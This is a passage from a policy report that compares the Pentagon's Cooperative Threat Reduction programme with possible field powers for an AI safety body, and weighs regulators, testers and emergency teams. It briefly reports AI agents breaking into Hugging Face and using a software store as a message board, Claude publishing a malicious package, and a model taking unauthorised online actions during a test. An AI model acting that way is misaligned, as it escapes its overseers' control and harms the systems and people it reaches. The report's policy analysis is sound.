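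This record supports both sides of the argument about relying on companies. Anthropic looked voluntarily, published what it found and corrected itself. But it had gone six months without noticing the January break-in, and it began looking only after a competitor's trouble became public. A public right to inspect test records would matter most in cases like these, where the victims don't know they have anything to report. Anthropic has given METR wider access than OpenAI did, including to employees, for an initial eight weeks, but this access too is by agreement.

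Government testers can also cause incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model's internet access in that test was intentional. A field team that ran dangerous models would need the same containment measures as the companies it visited.

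### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Inspectors on the Cape Ray could measure how much chemical agent went into the machine and test what came out. An inspector who watches a company delete a model can check every storage system the company names and still not know whether another copy exists. Even an honest company could, like Iraq, be unable to prove that nothing was left. OpenAI's late discovery of another version suggests how this could happen. A complete record of every copy, kept from the start of training, would help, but only if the company started the record before anyone had a reason to doubt the company's word.

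Ukraine wanted to get rid of its missiles and was not making new ones. AI companies are still building their models and hope to sell many of them. In that respect, the models are more like the new missiles Russia was developing, which CTR left alone. A company may welcome help with a prototype that has attacked the company's servers, but still resist a delay to its next product.

AI incidents can also move faster than any CTR project. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude put a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. CTR's usual 15-day wait after notifying Congress would be far too long in such a case. Speed matters less before and after an attack. OpenAI had its first alert two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, and the investigation lasted for weeks. A team that missed the worst hours could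 still have helped before or after them.

Most of the people who understand these models work for the companies that make them. CTR depended on Russian scientists in much the same way at Degelen. METR knew that it depended on OpenAI. Its investigators say they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

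Outsiders may need the companies' tools as well as their knowledge. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on AI agents to read them. Six days' work used about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI, equal to 4 percent of CAISSI's annual budget. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture. The safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse the attack, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own computers. A public team would need a model of this kind, tested and ready before an incident, much as DTRA needed a working machine before Syria agreed to disarm.

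### Where the comparison holds

Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a public team could get to know each of them, as CTR's managers came to know the Russian and Ukrainian ministries. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they cover large areas and use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph them during construction. Inspectors can use the photographs to decide where to ask for access, although the photographs cannot show which model is running inside.

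A thief can carry stolen weights on a portable drive, but needs large numbers of advanced chips to serve a very large model to many users or to run thousands of agents at once. Controls on chips therefore make stolen weights less useful. They offer less protection when the model is smaller or the thief needs only a few agents.

Owners sometimes want help, which made CTR possible. OpenAI first invited METR's team for two days, then asked it back twice and supplied more data when the investigators pointed out gaps. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists and went to the police. Both companies had suffered damage, so their interests largely matched the public's. But the agreed questions for METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, the two subjects on which an outside inspector was most likely to embarrass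 it.

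## Should an AI safety body have field powers of its own?

METR could study the OpenAI break-in only on terms that OpenAI accepted. A government body with a legal right to investigate could have chosen its own questions. That right is one of several field powers an AI safety body might have, and some are much less intrusive than others. The body could pay for better security at a company that wants it, or send specialists when a company requests help. It could also demand test records or order a company to stop training a model, without the company's consent.

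A person can sensibly support the first two and oppose the others, so it matters which of these powers each argument justifies.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

A tester who finds that a model is dangerous can tell the company, publish the result or take it to another agency. If the company disagrees and no agency has legal grounds to act, the company can release the model anyway. Supporters of field powers conclude that testing alone may change nothing.

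Findings can still have some force through the courts. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out that courts often rely on expert analysis in liability cases. They argue that if a government institute showed that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its uses, the maker could face claims large enough to bankrupt it. That prospect would deter a careful company. But it works only if the institute publishes its findings, which CAISSI has stopped doing, and damages awarded after a catastrophe would not undo it.

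In one costly case, the Pentagon's own reviewers correctly warned that local people would oppose a Russian rocket-motor plant planned under CTR, but the department paid for it anyway. It later began approving projects in phases, so that a warning would reach a senior official who had to make a decision, though the reviewers still had no veto. DTRA's export licence reviewers had a similar role, advising the licensing departments before those departments decided.

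This experience supports requiring someone with authority to respond to a serious finding before a company goes ahead, but it does not show that the testers should hold that authority.

### What researchers learn in the field

Zelikow and colleagues also give a reason to keep research and action close together. They write that the people who study a threat are usually the most expert at working out how to counter it. Vaccine scientists, for example, have to handle the germs they want to stop. In AI, a tester who had helped clean up after the Hugging Face break-in would know that agents had turned a software store into a message board, and could check for that in the next test.

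The Syrian mission gives this argument some support, though the engineers who designed the machine and repaired it at sea worked for the Army, not CTR. The Defense Department as a whole learned less than its field staff because it had no procedure for reviewing finished CTR projects.

AI researchers could also learn a good deal as guests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. But guests see only what the host is willing to show them, and a company is least likely to invite them in when it has handled something badly. The argument from learning therefore justifies a right to join incident responses and read the records, but does little to justify a power to halt or punish.

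### Who is ready when something goes wrong?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to go from a small foothold to administrator-level access. Nobody could recruit specialists, obtain their security clearances and negotiate access to a company's systems in that time.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the American centre to prepare for a crisis. The new centre, called CAISI+, would have 80 to 150 technical staff and separate directorates for testing, emergency response and research. Its director could send warnings straight to the president and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. The centre would also agree in advance with developers on how to access their models in a crisis. The Federation expects full capacity to take more than 18 months,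 partly because secure computing facilities take so long to build, so a government that started only after a disaster would be far too late.

One objection to sending an outside team is that the company's own engineers are already there and know the system. Automatic monitoring can also react faster than people sent from outside. A permanent emergency team might spend most of its time waiting, and budget committees tend to cut funding for such teams when there hasn't been a recent emergency.

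DTRA's experience suggests a cheaper arrangement. In Syria, Edgewood's working field team mattered far more than the headquarters the Pentagon had created for such missions. The AI equivalent of that team would be a list of people who test models every day and can be called away in an emergency. Most of the extra money would be spent on exercises, access agreements and forensic tools, including an AI model that will analyse an attack without refusing.

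A government can gain legal powers before it has the staff who know how to use them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary could stop a model on the advice of a centre that now has $10 million a year. The export control order against Anthropic in June 2026 was an early example of this problem, because the company said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

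### Would companies stop cooperating?

CAISSI and the UK institute see unreleased models because companies agree to show them. Companies might show much less to a body that could fine them or delay a product. They could bring lawyers to every meeting, write less down, or stop asking for opinions they did not legally need. For example, few developers would ask whether an unfinished model counted as a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409 if the answer could stop its release. Even METR's investigators, who had no power over OpenAI, considered the risk of discouraging openness.

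Congress could answer the objection by making access compulsory, as the EU has partly done. But legal compulsion is much better at securing records and access to the model than at getting people to speak candidly. UN inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere, yet they spent years trying to establish what Iraq had made. At Degelen, in contrast, Russian scientists gradually told American weapons designers where the plutonium was.

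Giving up compulsory powers does not guarantee access either. CTR could not punish Russia, yet Russia still ended most of the work. The chemical weapons inspectors stayed because a treaty gave them the right to be there. An AI company's consent could be just as temporary as Russia's, since it depends on what the company gains from the tests.

There is also some evidence that a credible threat can increase cooperation. Anthropic promised the government more help with security after the Commerce Department restricted two of its models. The company had a strong commercial reason to settle quickly, so the case is weak evidence of how frank its engineers were afterwards.

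Several companies now say they want binding rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects statements that leading developers made on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before each new threshold. These statements make a boycott of a new regulator less likely, but companies risk little by making them until there is a bill that would delay a particular product.

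One way to protect candour is to separate the people who collect evidence from the people who impose penalties. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking at the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The board can demand evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides what to do about them. The Federation wants the White House to study whether existing law leaves a gap and report to Congress, but it does not ask for similar powers over AI companies.

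### Who checks the body's own work?

A body that had installed a company's security system would have a reason to report that the system worked. Its report could mislead without anyone lying. On CTR's scorecard, for example, DTRA made its progress on chemical agent look much greater by measuring it against its own target.

AI testers have already come close to the same conflict. During one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model took unauthorised actions online. If the institute had also been Britain's official investigator of AI incidents, it would have had to investigate itself.

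Outside auditors are the usual remedy, and they did good work on CTR. The Pentagon's inspector general explained in detail why the two Russian disposal projects failed, but only after the department had spent the money. The Federation proposes that GAO review the enlarged centre after three years, and that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, assess its technical work. AI can change a lot in three years, so earlier and more frequent reviews would help, at least for any team that both carries out security work and judges it.

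Zelikow and colleagues would separate the roles further, with evaluators describing a model's risks and elected governments weighing them against its benefits. Evaluators would then face less pressure, because they would not have to defend a decision to allow or block a product. But a good test could still lead to a bad decision, as in any system where experts only advise.

### Could other agencies use their powers instead?

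Opponents of a new enforcement body can reasonably ask why the testers should not instead advise the agencies that already have compulsory powers, such as the Commerce Department and the FBI. Advising them would avoid building a second set of investigators and lawyers, and DTRA has usually worked this way, both on Fordow and through its reachback service.

But the commanders whom DTRA advises have clear authority to act on the answers. Given the gaps in American agencies' powers over AI, a good technical team might end up advising officials who lack the authority to act.

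Congress could fix that without giving the testers any compulsory powers. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) describes a House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Under such a law, the DTRA approach of advising whoever holds the power would look much better.

### The risk of political control

A president would have good reason to want control of a body that could halt any model. Officials could delay a critic's product, spare a friend's, or threaten a halt to win unrelated concessions. The turnover of directors at CAISSI and the White House's growing part in running it give little confidence that such a body would stay independent.

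CAISSI's lack of compulsory powers did not protect it from this. Still, a political official who controls a strong regulator can decide which companies do business, whereas control of a weak centre mainly lets the official suppress its reports.

Several people have suggested protections. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a panel of commissioners who would serve staggered terms, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one. Company fees could fund the regulator, which would protect it from Congress's annual budget decisions but make it depend on the firms it regulates.

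Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agrees that the government should have the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested decisions, because the science of assessing AI risk is too immature. He still trusts the government more than the companies to weigh the public's interests. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown.

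CTR has a different protection, because two cabinet secretaries, Congress and the host government all have a say in its work. One official would find it hard to misuse such a programme, though these checks have not prevented budget cuts. They are also too slow for an AI emergency. A compromise would let one official order a halt of a few days, which only a court or a second official could extend.

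### Four designs

The arguments above support different kinds of organisation, and the table compares four of them. Its staffing figures and response times are rough estimates based on DTRA's experience, existing AI bodies and the Federation's plan.

| Design | Powers | Staff | Response time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body only | Tests models, publishes results and recommends changes | Dozens to hundreds of testing specialists | Weeks for a full test | Companies and other agencies can ignore it |
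| Testing body with an on-call technical team | As above, and joins incidents; other agencies compel | About 80 to 150 technical staff | Hours, if access terms already exist | The agencies it advises may lack legal grounds to act |
| Security work at consenting companies | Pays for protection, installs it and checks it; can withhold money | Dozens of managers, with contractors doing most of the work | Months to start a project | Companies can refuse, and rich ones may not need the money |
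| Regulator that can halt training or release | Demands records, enters, stops work and imposes penalties | Testers, inspectors and lawyers | A day for a halt order; months for a disputed licence | Errors and political misuse do more damage |

A government could combine these roles. DTRA has paid for security work, sent inspectors and advised people with compulsory powers, though it did each under different laws and with different staff.

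### Testing without the power to block

OpenAI proposed a version of the first design in June 2026. Khan (2026) examined it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The plan would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The centre could recommend changes but could not block the model. The company would publish the findings, explain its response, and remain liable for severe harm. If the centre missed its deadline for any reason, the company could release the model without penalty.

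Khan thinks the plan has a legitimate purpose, since it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. She objects mainly to the deadline, because the evaluation would have the least force when the centre was busiest, perhaps because several companies had released models at once. She suggests giving the centre a limited extension.

She also worries that the centre would develop its tests together with the companies. Some of this is unavoidable because much of the expertise is in their laboratories. But whoever designs the tests strongly influences which models count as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. CTR had a comparable weakness at Krasnoyarsk, where auditors relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside the fuel containers.

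OpenAI's plan also calls for independent auditors, who would need government certification. Khan points out that there are only about five leading developers. With so few, government staff could do the assessments themselves. That might be quicker than creating an industry of private auditors, and companies would not be paying the people who assess them.

### A team on call

The Federation's enlarged centre fits the second design. It would test models and warn the president, and other parts of the government would decide what to do. The Federation estimates that the centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The lower running cost is nearly seven times CAISSI's budget, but the upper one is about half of what Congress gave CTR for 2026.

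Much of the setup money would go on a secure computing facility. Some tests require a complete copy of a model's weights, and a government building that held several companies' weights would attract foreign spies. The Federation says the centre would have to avoid holding weights unless its computers were secure enough. The risk of espionage is a good reason to be careful about giving any AI safety body the power to take custody of a model. CTR usually left weapons with their owners until crews destroyed them.

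Zelikow and colleagues propose something close to this design, though they are more concerned with hostile states and would build an alliance of governments. They want public institutions that can evaluate threats and help develop countermeasures, using secret intelligence that companies do not have. Guidance would be voluntary at first and become technical standards as research improves. They also suggest that governments prepare extraordinary measures in case AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Their plan depends on governments knowing enough about the most advanced models to decide when to use those measures.

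### Paying for security, as CTR does

The third design has the strongest link to CTR but the weakest support among these proposals. The closest current policy is the June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs security agencies to help industry protect data centres and AI technology. The memorandum lacks the dedicated account and standing law that made CTR dependable.

The leading developers can afford their own security. A public programme would make more sense for the smaller organisations around them, such as platforms that share models, university laboratories and cloud companies that agents might use as a base. Some of them may want protection but lack the money or specialists, as Ukraine did. The government could also ask for a right to inspect the equipment it paid for, which would give it limited access without a general power of entry.

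Under this design, companies would lobby for the contracts, and a programme that had spent heavily on a project might be reluctant to stop it. The Pentagon kept paying for the Russian rocket-motor plant long after the first warnings. Paying only after an independent check of the finished work would reduce that risk.

Neither the Federation's memo nor ControlAI's brief mentions DTRA or Nunn-Lugar. The Federation uses the transportation safety board as a model, while ControlAI uses American regulators of shares and medicines. Zelikow and colleagues discuss problems with older arms control analogies. Domestic regulators are a better model for compelling a company under the government's own laws, but CTR is more useful for learning how to secure a hazard whose owner can refuse to cooperate.

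ControlAI recommends against putting an AI regulator in the Defense Department, which DTRA is part of, or in the intelligence agencies, because legal restrictions on how they deal with Americans would make it difficult to work with American companies. The accusations over CTR's biological laboratories are another, more practical reason not to copy DTRA too closely, since its military role made it easier for Russia to cast suspicion on the work.

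### Regulators that could halt a model

ControlAI wants the most extensive version of the fourth design. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 calculations. Cloud companies and data centres able to perform more than 10^17 calculations a second would need a second type of licence, and would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. A third type would cover applications built on licensed models. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application.

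The data centre threshold is low enough that about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, can reach it. A data centre running nonstop at that speed would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 calculations that require a training licence, so the rule would cover many sites that could not train a leading model in a useful time. ControlAI would also forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Amodei notes, in a passage Lifland quotes, that companies have for years used models for routine work such as writing code to filter data, so a literal ban would prohibit ordinary practice.

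Amodei's own plan would allow such work but slow it down. In June 2026, he first asked for a legal power to block dangerous releases, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November version would also let the government block companies from training models or using them internally. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead.

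His plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same forecasting group to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Gould and Bostock say the delay is short because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use. Such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. But even if the wait did little to slow the field, it would give inspectors two to three times as long as the 30 days that developers may now offer the government.

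Three proposals in Congress would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before even internal use.

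The first two would leave testing to independent organisations. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would resemble the DTRA teams that monitored American companies' satellite launches abroad. Those teams, however, had the narrow task of protecting particular technical data. An AI evaluator would have to judge whether a new and poorly understood model was safe enough to use, and companies would have more reason to dispute that judgment.

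The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That goes well beyond anything in DTRA's experience. CTR destroyed existing weapons with their owners' agreement and never controlled how fast anyone could develop new ones.

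A law may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But the White House may respond coolly, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). If the president vetoed a bill, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

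### Who benefits from regulation?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a big laboratory can spread over one family of models but a business with many small custom models cannot. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic". The title of its report summarises his view: *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

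His point about costs is a strong objection to a licensing scheme that reaches every sizeable data centre, but a weaker one to rules for the few companies that train the most capable models. Khan observes that OpenAI's promise to protect small firms depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the evaluation, neither of which the company specified. A high threshold also creates a safety risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

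Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of company proposals but does not share Sacks's preference for leaving safety to developers. He thinks a race among unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst results. He also notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company can be sincere about a danger and still benefit from the rule it proposes. That benefit is a reason for the government to write its own tests and thresholds, but it does not settle whether the rule is good.

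In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on preparing society. They accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to determine the pace of its effects. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform.

Resilience also requires fieldwork, but mostly at the places an AI system might harm. A public team could help a hospital repair software flaws or a small company recover from an attack, and it would need only their consent. This work would be useful no matter which company or country built the model, even if its weights were already public. It would help much less against a model that could cause damage faster than hospitals and companies could repair their systems.
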